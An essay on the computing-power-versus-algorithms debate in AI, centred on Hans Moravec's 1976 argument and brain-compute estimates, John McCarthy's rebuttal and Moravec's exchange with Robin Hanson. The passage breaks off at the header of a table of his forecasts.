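# Computing Power versus Better Algorithms in Artificial Intelligence, and Whether Hans Moravec Overvalued Computing Power

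## What is in dispute: computing power, data and algorithms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as recognising a face or proving a theorem. Human-level AI, the goal against which many researchers measure progress, would match people at all such tasks. Researchers have long disagreed about what prevents it. Some hold that computers have been too slow, while others hold that computers are fast enough, or soon will be, but that nobody yet knows how to program them to do it.

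The roboticist Hans Moravec earned his doctorate at Stanford University in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot that found its way through obstacle courses. He then directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he argued that computers were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and he later forecast when they would catch up.

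Critics say that forecasters of this kind overvalued computing power. Whether they did depends on what "computing power" includes and what the forecasters claimed about it.

### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, and researchers count it in operations. One of Moravec's examples is a simple image filter that takes the brightness of each point in a picture and subtracts the average brightness around it. On a PDP-10, a common research computer of the 1970s, the filter took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 points. The machine executed roughly a million instructions a second, so the filter took about ten million instructions, or about 150 for each point. Moravec measures computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Neural networks are programs built from many simple linked units, and they learn by adjusting the strength of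 the links. The usual unit of compute for them is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Training compute is all the calculation used to produce a model, the network that results from learning. In 2012, a team from Google and Stanford used 16,000 processors to train a network with more than a billion links on millions of still frames from online videos, until it picked out the shape of a cat. Running compute is the calculation a finished system does to perform a task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on running compute to search through possible moves during the game.

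Data are the information that a system learns from or works on, such as the video frames in the Google experiment. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Repeated subtraction and long division give the same answer when dividing 8,400 by 7, but repeated subtraction takes 1,200 steps while long division takes a few.

A representation is the form in which someone describes a problem or a piece of knowledge to a program. A triangle can be a drawing, three pairs of coordinates or a set of statements about its sides and angles. The choice affects how well the program performs. Moravec (2000) notes in *Ripples and Puddles* that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1963 combined coordinate arithmetic with large searches to match the visual intuition of a fair human geometer.

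Loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. A language model's loss on a word, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the model gave that word. If the model gave the word that comes next a probability of one half, its loss is one bit. At a probability of nine tenths, the loss is about 0.15 bits. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for calculating a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute.

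### Why "brute force" and "elegant" are relative

Brute force means solving a problem by using a simple method to try or process very many possibilities. People usually contrast it with elegance, which means solving the problem in few steps. Most real programs combine the two, and chess programs are the standard example. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) traces chess machines from a beginner's rating in 1956 to the world champion's level in 1997. He credits "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, careful scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

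Even that last item relies on an ingenious algorithm. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining 35 to the sixth power, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. Alpha-beta pruning, the procedure behind Deep Blue's search, drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it can reach the same choice by examining only about 86,000 sequences. Whether Deep Blue seems like brute force or rather elegant therefore depends on whether one considers the positions it searched or the far larger number it avoided searching.

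Specialized hardware also makes it hard to separate computing power from algorithms. By Moravec's estimate, Deep Blue's special-purpose chips searched chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. Its general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS, so a factor of some 3,000 in what looks like raw power came from designing circuits for chess.

The label is also applied to learning systems. *Intelligence is not Artificial* describes the Google network of 2012 as "brute force with little or no sophistication". But a network with a billion links needs a rule for which way to adjust each one, because trying settings at random would never finish. That rule is an algorithm, and it did not come from adding processors.

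Moravec treated compute and ingenuity as partly interchangeable. Writing his image filter in Lisp, a programming language that is convenient for people but slow to run, would have taken less time than writing machine code by hand, but the filter would have needed 10 to 100 times the computing power. He later applied the same reasoning to the whole of AI. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron would need enormous compute but comparatively little insight into how thinking works. A highly abstract program might conceivably run on the personal computers of 2000, but finding it could take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses". On this view, the dispute is about how much compute a good idea saves and how hard the idea is to find.

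### Four claims about compute

Arguments about computing power tend to run together four claims:

1. Necessity: human-level AI requires a large amount of compute.
2. Sufficiency: a large amount of compute is enough to produce it.
3. Pace: the growth of compute sets the speed at which AI improves.
4. Priority: buying more compute is the best use of money and effort.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, did so in his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He denied that greater computing power was either necessary or sufficient for AI, but granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

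Moravec argued from the start that human-level AI requires a large amount of computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) complained that the field had ignored its shortage of computing power. A single human-level program on an old machine would disprove the strict claim that such power is necessary. Success on a large machine could not prove it, because that would show only that one approach works. Moravec conceded this in his later remark about abstract programs on existing computers. A practical version of the claim remains, that people are unlikely to find a program that needs little computing power before they find one that needs a lot.

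Critics most often attack the claim that computing power is sufficient for intelligence, but it is hard to find anyone who made it. The serious version must be that enough computing power will produce intelligence with methods already known, or with methods that ordinary trial and error will find, since nobody thinks that a fast computer with no program is intelligent. Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, thought that the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil "and many others" were betting on processor power. The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, similarly reads Kurzweil as assuming that brute force will be enough once hardware matches the brain. Yet Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, wrote that raw speed and memory "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence", and that their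 architecture and organisation matter at least as much.

Replying to the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Moravec expected "other bottlenecks" to appear if a few researchers were given enormous computing power overnight. He also assumed that AI would need a good deal of engineering trial and error, an amount he thought feasible because evolution had produced natural intelligence in, by his estimate, no more than about 10^18 survival experiments. This position is more guarded than the one a Chinese-language profile, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), credits him with, which is that enough computing power will bring forth intelligence.

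The claim Moravec defended at greatest length is that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware (*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998). Part of his evidence was that the typical computer in AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a period when he thought the field stalled. Hanson asked whether the claim was about the median researcher's computer or the best one anyone had. If it was the median researcher's, then firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed up progress. If it was the best one, Moravec needed to show what that machine was.

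Hanson's other, more fundamental objection was that progress had tracked hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they saw them as limited by processor speed. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster processors to help with those. Moravec answered that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, a claim about the 1990s that leaves room for other limits later.

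To test the priority claim, Moravec sketched a small model in the same exchange. A researcher and a basic workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each must wait until year 20. Firing some of them and giving the others larger machines brings the date forward:

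| Researchers | Compute for each, in workstations | Year in which the hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

If anything, the model understates the case for hardware, since it leaves the salaries of the departed researchers unspent. Yet Moravec, the person most associated with the pace claim, did not accept the priority claim in its extreme form. He declined to recommend the bottom row because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error, and that useful discoveries depend partly on luck, which "depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a function giving the rate of successful trials for any mix of machines and people. He pointed out that without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers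 when the hardware became cheap.

### The case that forecasters overvalued compute

The opposing argument turns up in several writers, usually in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on how a system examines information, and not only on how much it gets through.
2. Examining the same information in several ways, and combining the results, achieves what a vast volume of data examined in one way cannot.
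3. Moravec and other forecasters predicted human-level AI by counting operations per second, which is a measure of volume.
4. Therefore they overvalued computing power.

Lloyd (2019), in *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, gives a version of premise 1, that raw information-processing power is not the same as sophisticated information-processing power. He is criticizing forecasts like Kurzweil's and does not mention Moravec. Some of his evidence is weak. His complaint that Microsoft Word has got worse since 1995 while computers got faster is about commercial software and has little bearing on AI research.

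Premise 2 draws on Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field. In *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, Minsky, Singh and Sloman (2004) wanted machines that combine several ways to represent knowledge, make inferences and learn. Minsky gave the reason in *Knowledge needs Multiple Representations*, where he wrote that each point of view may get around some deficiencies of the others.

If both premises are true, they count against the claim that computing power is sufficient, which Kurzweil explicitly disavowed and Moravec hedged. Computing power could still be necessary, because a system that examines everything in several ways might need a great deal of it. The premises also do not settle the questions of pace and priority, which depend on how much progress an extra unit of compute has produced compared with an extra unit of thought.

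Marcus considered whether AI might arrive through faster machines, through better learning algorithms or more data, or through an understanding of what evolution built into the human brain. He favored the last of these, citing as evidence that no machine could write an essay good enough for a first-year composition class or pass a science exam for thirteen-year-olds. Language models have since done both, through a combination of faster machines, more data and better algorithms. This is evidence against his view, but it doesn't show which of those ingredients contributed most.

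### Vast data and many operations

As stated, the argument also uses "volume" inconsistently. In premise 2 the word means the amount of data, and in premise 3 it means the number of operations, which can vary independently of the amount of data.

People who say that AI needs more of something have meant different things. Humphrys, in *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, lists the demand for speed separately from the demand for larger networks and more memory. A speaker in Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* similarly distinguishes two kinds of brute force, Deep Blue's consideration of a great many positions and speech recognition's need for many examples. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a machine can perform billions of operations with them without any further data.

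Moravec's early argument was about operations. In his 1976 estimate, the human visual system handles ten images a second and applies about a thousand simple operations to each, with successive layers of the brain forming more and more abstract representations of what the eye sees. Most of the work he counted was therefore repeated processing of the same picture. Minsky had something slightly different in mind, separate viewpoints that make up for one another's gaps rather than layers that build on one another. Still, because Moravec was counting repeated processing, an objection to piling up data does not affect his original case. Premise 2 may even help him, since examining one body of data in five ways takes roughly five times as many operations as examining it once.

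Computing power and data are easy to confuse today because they usually increase together in neural network training, where each additional example requires more operations. By 1998 Moravec was discussing both, and told Hanson that human intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" (trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of memory). When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up gathering that knowledge, Moravec replied that larger systems would need far more attention to data gathering than anyone had yet given it.

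In a 2026 interview reported by Huxiu, Moravec said he had not foreseen that advanced AI would develop its abilities from data. He had expected programs made of modules, with people writing the code for each function. His mistake was undervaluing data and learning, which is different from overvaluing computing power.

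## Moravec's argument for raw computing power, and McCarthy's reply

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was working on computer vision at Stanford, with John McCarthy as his adviser. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision as fast as the pictures came in, so it had to be even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. This view went against the orthodoxy of the time. By Moravec's account, McCarthy thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

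Moravec dated *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* 12 May 1976, and McCarthy's comments on it are in a file dated 29 May. Moravec argued that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to build, because evolution produced it several times. He said that animals that come near human ability have very large nervous systems, and that the computers used in AI were about a million times less powerful. He thought this shortage led researchers to spend their time looking for efficient methods that might not exist. With ample power, they could try inefficient methods, compare them by experiment and use the machines to improve the results. McCarthy disputed most of these steps, although he shared Moravec's optimism and conceded part of the conclusion.

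### Intelligence evolved more than once

Moravec argues that intelligence has evolved separately in different animals, so people should be able to build it too, and "in short order". His first example is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans was something like a hydra, a small animal with a primitive net of nerve cells. In a film by Jacques Cousteau, an octopus worked out how to reach a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After many failed attempts, it wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. His other example is birds, which separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. Crows can see how many objects there are without counting for groups of up to seven, compared with three or four for people, and birds do their more advanced learning with forebrain regions that mammals lack.

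Later research supports him on birds. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) describes two studies in *Science* which found that birds, reptiles and mammals developed complex brain circuits independently, with different cell types and embryonic development. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) also reports that the circuits behind intelligence probably arose separately in birds and mammals.

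Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Moravec's essay and spell out the reasoning behind arguments like his. Evolution produced human intelligence, so doing so must not be hard for evolution. What is not hard for evolution should not be extremely hard for engineers. But any species able to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in 10^1000. We can therefore infer little from our own existence about how likely intelligence is to evolve.

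The repeated evolution of intelligence is better evidence, because people could have existed to ask the question even if octopuses and crows had never become clever. Shulman and Bostrom think such cases count against any enormous obstacle between a primitive nervous system and a crow's brain. There could still be one between crows and humans, since no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, or in evolving the nervous system itself, which all these animals inherited from the same ancestor. An octopus's way of thinking also may not scale up, much as a chess program's methods do not carry over to other tasks.

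In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy agreed with the general optimism but objected to several details. He thought evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower levels of life, perhaps before sex appeared. If anything, this helps Moravec, since it leaves less time for brains to evolve. Moravec had also argued that neural nets must have overwhelming advantages because all modern animals of more than a few cells have them. McCarthy replied that evolution cannot reach some possible designs, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood and that Moravec was only comparing nerves with hormones. This reply matters for the rest of Moravec's essay because, if engineers can use designs that evolution could not, brain size is a poor guide to the size of the computer they need.

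### Large nervous systems and small computers

Moravec claimed that every animal of near-human intelligence has about a hundred billion neurons. He said that imaging vision takes a billion neurons, a bee's fast but stereotyped behaviour a million, and a slug's life a thousand. He estimated from two rough calculations that the human brain has about a million times the computing power of the PDP-10.

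Moravec's own examples fit this scale badly, because he had just credited some birds with the intellectual level of the highest mammals, and birds have small brains. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structures at Ruhr University Bochum, told Quanta Magazine, in a passage quoted in *Research in Natural Intelligence*, that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Birds pack their neurons more tightly, so the difference in neuron count is smaller than the difference in mass, but the comparison still suggests that organisation matters as well as size. It doesn't remove Moravec's gap, because even if a better design reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 40, a millionfold shortfall would still be 25,000-fold.

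McCarthy thought a good program could save much more computation than Moravec allowed. Moravec first calculated that the PDP-10 was too slow for vision by a factor of 1.6 million. He cut this to 100,000 because a computer, unlike the eye, need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. McCarthy replied in his *Comments*, "I demand more than a factor of 16". He did not say how much more, but the demand was reasonable. A program that runs one operation over a whole picture and another 999 over only the most interesting hundredth of it does about a ninetieth of the full work. Even with that saving, the PDP-10 would have been too slow by a factor of more than 17,000.

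### How a shortage of power distorts research

Moravec starts his explanation of why computing power matters with the difficulty of design. The number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of its parts. If a device has 12 parts and ten options for each, trying every combination takes 10^12 trials. Perfecting four sub-assemblies of three parts each takes only four times 1,000, or 4,000, trials, plus some effort to plan the whole.

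A system built in stages will probably use more parts than the best possible design and run less efficiently. Moravec thought evolution had worked in stages, going from molecules to cells to organs. He presumed that something equivalent to a human being could be vastly smaller and more efficient, but that evolution on Earth had lacked the time and space to find it. So even in 1976 he accepted that a compact design for intelligence probably exists, but he doubted that looking for it directly was the quickest way to achieve machine intelligence.

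A researcher with plenty of computing power can test an idea with a clumsy program and tidy it up later, while one without it has to make the program efficient before finding out whether the idea works. Moravec thought AI researchers were stuck in the second position, looking for solutions that needed little computing "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With faster machines, they could run rival schemes against each other. Compilers, the programs that translate what people write into machine instructions, could take over making the code efficient. Early systems, though "inefficient kludges", would help to improve themselves. Moravec expected the end result to be as clever and efficient as anything designed from theory, and to arrive sooner.

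Moravec thought so few colleagues agreed with him for two reasons. Some feared that admitting the shortage of computing power would make AI look impractical and cost it funding. Others were guilty of "scientific snobbery" because they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the main task is to find the laws. Moravec saw problems of scale and complexity that incremental improvements and occasional insights would solve. He wondered where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had first looked for the universal laws of rocket construction.

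By 1998 Moravec put less weight on attitudes. In a reply to Hanson, he said AI had weak computers mainly because it never had enough money for a supercomputer. He called the belief that more power was unnecessary, which he attributed to "McCarthy and others", a minor reason.

In his 1976 essay, Moravec wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, but that the results were "embarrassingly sparse". This seems to undermine his argument, because it suggests that faster computers had not helped. According to his later account, general computer power grew a hundred thousand fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI's share of it went into cheaper and more numerous machines, so the power available to each program barely changed. If that is right, the disappointing results before 1976 are not evidence for or against the value of more computing power.

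### "With enough power anything will fly"

Moravec illustrated his argument with the history of flight, in which the engine stands for computing power and the wing for the algorithm. Birds, bats and insects proved that flight was possible before people managed it, just as animals prove that intelligence is possible. An aircraft without enough engine power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to get off the ground, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Designers can best refine the wings after some experience with poor aeroplanes.

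His example of too little power was the steam aircraft of Samuel Langley, an American scientist who tried to build a flying machine before the Wright brothers. It was a poor choice, because Langley's models made two successful flights in 1896, according to Monash University, and his full-size machine of 1903 had a petrol engine with power to spare. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* reports that the engine produced 52 horsepower in testing. The machine still fell into the Potomac. The Wright brothers flew nine days later with about 12 horsepower, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*. Monash University attributes Langley's failure to spending too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses a large aircraft would bear.

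The team with the smaller engine and the better design therefore flew first. Power still mattered, since the Wrights could not have taken off from level ground without an engine. But a shingle with a rocket attached can't be steered, and Moravec's slogan leaves out control, which the Wrights had worked on for years.

They had done much of that work with gliders. This partly supports Moravec, who wanted people to learn from imperfect machines instead of designing the ideal one on paper. It also helps McCarthy, because a glider lets an inventor test a wing before a suitable engine exists. The two men's most concrete disagreement came to be about whether AI researchers could similarly test a method before they had the computing power to use it.

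### Were there known brute-force solutions?

Moravec wrote that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" but that they were impractical on the machines of the time. McCarthy's *Comments* call the claim "simply false".

Moravec did not list the solutions, though for some problems they do exist in a sense. A program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end, or prove a theorem by generating every possible proof, shortest first, until one was valid. Both methods work because the program can use the rules of chess or logic to check whether it has succeeded. Nobody in 1976 could write down a test for success at understanding a story, or at recognising a chair in any position and light, so there was no procedure for a faster machine to run.

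Even where brute force is available, a millionfold increase in computing power adds only a little depth to a search. A typical chess position has 35 legal moves, so each extra move of lookahead multiplies the work by 35. A million times the power is therefore enough for about four more moves, or about eight with alpha-beta pruning at its best. Those extra moves make a chess program much stronger, but if a proof is a hundred steps long with ten options at each step, the same increase extends the search by just six steps.

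McCarthy was right about this sentence, but the rest of Moravec's argument does not depend on it. The argument requires only that some wasteful methods were worth trying, not that anyone already knew which ones would work.

### McCarthy's test

McCarthy also proposed a way to settle the matter for vision. On a picture of a million points, the PDP-10 would need 160 seconds for each of the thousand or so operations in Moravec's estimate, or 160,000 seconds (about 44 hours) in total. McCarthy's *Comments* put the time on the KL-10, a newer model, at 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force solution to vision was known, Moravec should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

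The challenge is a good one because it separates speed from knowledge. A slow computer running the right program gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. Moravec could not have met the challenge because, although he had estimated how many operations the brain applies to a picture, he did not know what those operations were beyond early steps such as detecting edges and motion.

The PDP-10's small memory gave him some excuse. By Moravec's figures, it held about 9.4 million bits, and a picture of a million points at eight bits each takes up 8 million of them. That left almost no room for the program or its intermediate results, except on much slower disks.

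A better defence is that the test requires a finished method, while Moravec complained mainly about the difficulty of finding one. Suppose that finding the right operations takes a thousand trial runs, each on one picture. At 160,000 seconds a run on the PDP-10, the search takes five years. It takes one year on the KL-10 and less than three minutes on a machine a million times faster than the PDP-10.

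Moravec's own research had much the same problem. In the 1978 version of his argument, he described trying to make a vehicle with a television camera find its way around obstacles. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, so one experiment took hours. Many promising changes would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so an experiment would have taken days or weeks. Some of these changes needed hardly any new programming. For instance, he thought that taking pictures much less than two feet apart would almost certainly improve the results.

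McCarthy's test therefore refutes the claim that solutions to vision were known, but not the complaint that slow computers were delaying the search for them.

### What McCarthy thought was missing

In his *Comments*, McCarthy mainly doubted the current ideas in AI, and saw no guarantee that they could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the time could achieve human-level intelligence, "and perhaps human-level vision", if someone programmed them well enough, but he gave no argument for this in the comments.

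McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still thought the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do a task as well as people, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. His example was chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. He compared this to geneticists organising fruit fly races and breeding flies to win them. In the board game Go, people divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how the parts interact. Programs could not do this, and they played badly. McCarthy expected that a better understanding of such mechanisms would lead to human-level chess programs that did far less calculation.

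This explains why heavy computation bothered him, but it depends on the assumption that an efficient mechanism exists and that people can find it. Moravec estimated that the brain itself does a great deal of computation. Go programs also improved in a different way from the one McCarthy had in mind. They began to beat the best players in 2016, after learning from enormous numbers of games, without their designers first working out how people divide up the board.

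McCarthy's concession brings him closer to Moravec than his other remarks suggest. If the shortest path to AI may well include a millionfold increase in computing power, faster computers are worth having even if a perfect program could do without them. The two still disagreed about what else AI needed. McCarthy thought it needed fundamental ideas, whereas Moravec thought engineering and experiment would supply most of what was missing.

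### How Moravec restated the argument

Moravec wrote a popular version in 1978, and the magazine *Analog* published it in February 1979. He kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions, which McCarthy had called false two years earlier. But he now expected intelligent machines to take about as long as other technological accomplishments, having earlier promised them "in short order".

He also strengthened the argument from evolution, writing that if a device is too difficult for human technology to build, people should not expect to find it in nature either. The evidence does not support a claim this strong. Even if intelligence takes extraordinary luck to evolve, the beings that evolve it will find it in nature, however hard it is to engineer.

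More important for the dispute, Moravec's forecast depended on software as well as hardware. He first supposed that the hardware for human equivalence would be available in ten years, then wrote, "Suppose further that software development keeps pace". He expected thinking machines to begin to appear only if both assumptions held. He thought the software would get easier to write because big computers are great programming aids, but he still treated software progress as a separate condition. That condition takes up one sentence in a long article mostly about hardware, so readers could easily miss it.

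In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec considered McCarthy's alternative more seriously. He allowed that a highly abstract program might run on existing computers. But he warned that even the most efficient one might need many times the power and memory of a personal computer, and might be "superhumanly difficult" to devise, though he added that nobody knew.

Moravec also wrote that the belief that hardware was already sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret that data. McCarthy had made a similar distinction in 1976, when he was confident that existing machines could be intelligent but added a "perhaps" for vision.

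### Did he think computing power was enough?

Moravec's plans for using the power do not fit that reading, though some of his phrases suggest it, above all the slogan about flight and the sentence about brute force. He called computing power "an essential ingredient", and he devoted a section of the 1976 essay to programming a large network of processors with adapted versions of the languages Lisp and Algol. He described these outlines as "only partly baked" and expected even careful designs to look naive once people had used a working machine. Looking back in 2004, Moravec said that the growing computer was to be "a platform to evolve the algorithms", which means the algorithms still had to be developed.

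Moravec came closest to claiming that computing power was enough in a 2000 description of how a robot industry might repeat the evolution of animal minds. He wrote that no great intellectual leaps should be necessary, because "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice". If he meant blind trial and error, this is very doubtful. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time of their estimate managed 10^16, and they thought that a century of hardware progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Better search methods might reduce the requirement by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, but they had no good way to tell which.

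Moravec wanted a guided search rather than a blind one, with well-chosen selection criteria and a large industry whose engineers and customers would keep the robots that worked. He also expected later generations of robots to include reasoning programs from traditional AI.

From 1976 to 2000, Moravec held that once there is enough computing power, ordinary engineering and guided trial and error can produce artificial intelligence without a fundamental breakthrough. He never held that computing power alone is enough, but his claim is still a strong one. McCarthy rejected it when he doubted that a billionfold increase in computing power would be enough to make the ideas of 1976 work.

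## Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and how his dates fared

To forecast when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI, Moravec had to estimate how much computing the brain does. Between 1974 and 1998, his estimate rose from one trillion operations per second to ten trillion, and then to a hundred trillion. At first he relied partly on how often neurons can switch, but later he estimated how much computing a program needs to do the same job as a known part of the nervous system.

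### The two sums of 1976

In his 1976 essay, Moravec first estimated that the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10, then cut that factor to 100,000. He assumed that the visual system performs 1,000 operations on each of ten images a second, or 10,000 whole-picture operations a second, and multiplied this by the 160 seconds that the PDP-10 needed for each operation. He took the figure of 1,000 from anatomy, because the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies a single operation. This assumes that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye.

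Moravec's second estimate covered the whole brain and used a measure from information theory. He defined a device's compute power as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it could reach in a given time, expressed in bits per second. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. That gives 40 billion bits every millisecond, or 40 trillion bits per second.

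In a microsecond, the PDP-10 could execute one of 32 instructions on one of 16 registers and one of about 262,000 memory locations. That makes 2^27 combinations, so its compute power was at most 27 million bits per second. The brain's was about 1.5 million times as great. Moravec also lowered the computer's figure to 8.5 million bits per second, because many sequences of instructions have the same outcome in any order. This would raise the ratio to 4.7 million. He settled on "about a million".

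This second calculation is much weaker than it looks, because it treats the brain and the computer differently. Moravec counted every component of the brain as free to switch at any moment, but for the computer he counted only the instructions its designers had provided. He calculated that if a computer could be rewired for each task, a processor with 100,000 devices, each switching in 100 nanoseconds, would reach a trillion bits per second. The brain's figure was only 40 times higher when both were measured by their components. Moravec acknowledged that much of the millionfold difference came from this unequal counting, and added that rewiring a machine for each task would take far more programming time.

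Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is also inflated by the assumption that a neuron is as likely to fire as to stay silent in any millisecond. If a neuron fires ten times a second on average, it is silent in most milliseconds and therefore easy to predict. Moravec's own formula then gives it about 0.08 bits per millisecond instead of one, which lowers the brain's total by a factor of twelve.

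### The retina as a yardstick

By the mid-1980s Moravec had a better method. He compared the retina, which researchers understand unusually well, with robot vision programs that do similar work. This gave him a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions without requiring a theory of what a single neuron computes.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, set out the mature version:

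1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so an image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

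The first three steps are fairly solid, at least for the functions Moravec listed, because a programmer can check them against working software. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the fourth. By his figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, so scaling by neuron count would have multiplied the retina's computing power by only 1,000, giving one trillion operations per second. Scaling by volume gives a hundred times more. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had used 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion, though he later remembered having scaled by neuron count. He changed to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. A larger neuron may do more computing, but his calculation does not show that computing increases in proportion to size.

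He also seems to have underestimated the size of the retina, which he described as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Anatomists usually describe the adult human retina as covering about 72% of a sphere 22 millimetres across, or roughly 11 square centimetres. With this area and Moravec's thickness, the brain has about 2,700 times the retina's volume, and the estimate falls to 2.7 trillion operations per second, which is within a factor of three of his first figure.

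Moravec checked his estimate in two ways, but neither adds much support. He first compared the brain with Deep Blue, which played chess at about Kasparov's level with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency, so he could have picked a figure to fit almost any estimate. His second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS, which is the ratio that computers have traditionally had. But the ratio in computers comes from what customers find convenient, as Moravec explained, and one byte per synapse was a guess.

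Moravec also assumed that very efficient programs could reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. A hundred million MIPS spread over 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is therefore the speed at which a computer could match a brain if somebody found the right algorithms.

### What he forecast, and for what price

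Moravec turned each estimate into a date by projecting how fast the price of computation would fall. In 1976 a bare processor and memory somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. He expected the price to fall a hundredfold in five years, because cheap processors were about to enter consumer goods, and tenfold in the next five. A million dollars would then buy human equivalence, his term for a computer that matches his estimate of the brain's speed.

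In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast that if computing kept improving at the same rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach the same speed by 2030. These two dates explain most of the disagreement about what he forecast. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, gives the date as about 2028, and *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) gives it as the 2030s, for a machine costing about $1,000. Others have judged him by the 2010 date. Moravec himself recalled forecasting a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

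| Forecast made | Operations per second for a brain | Machine and price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
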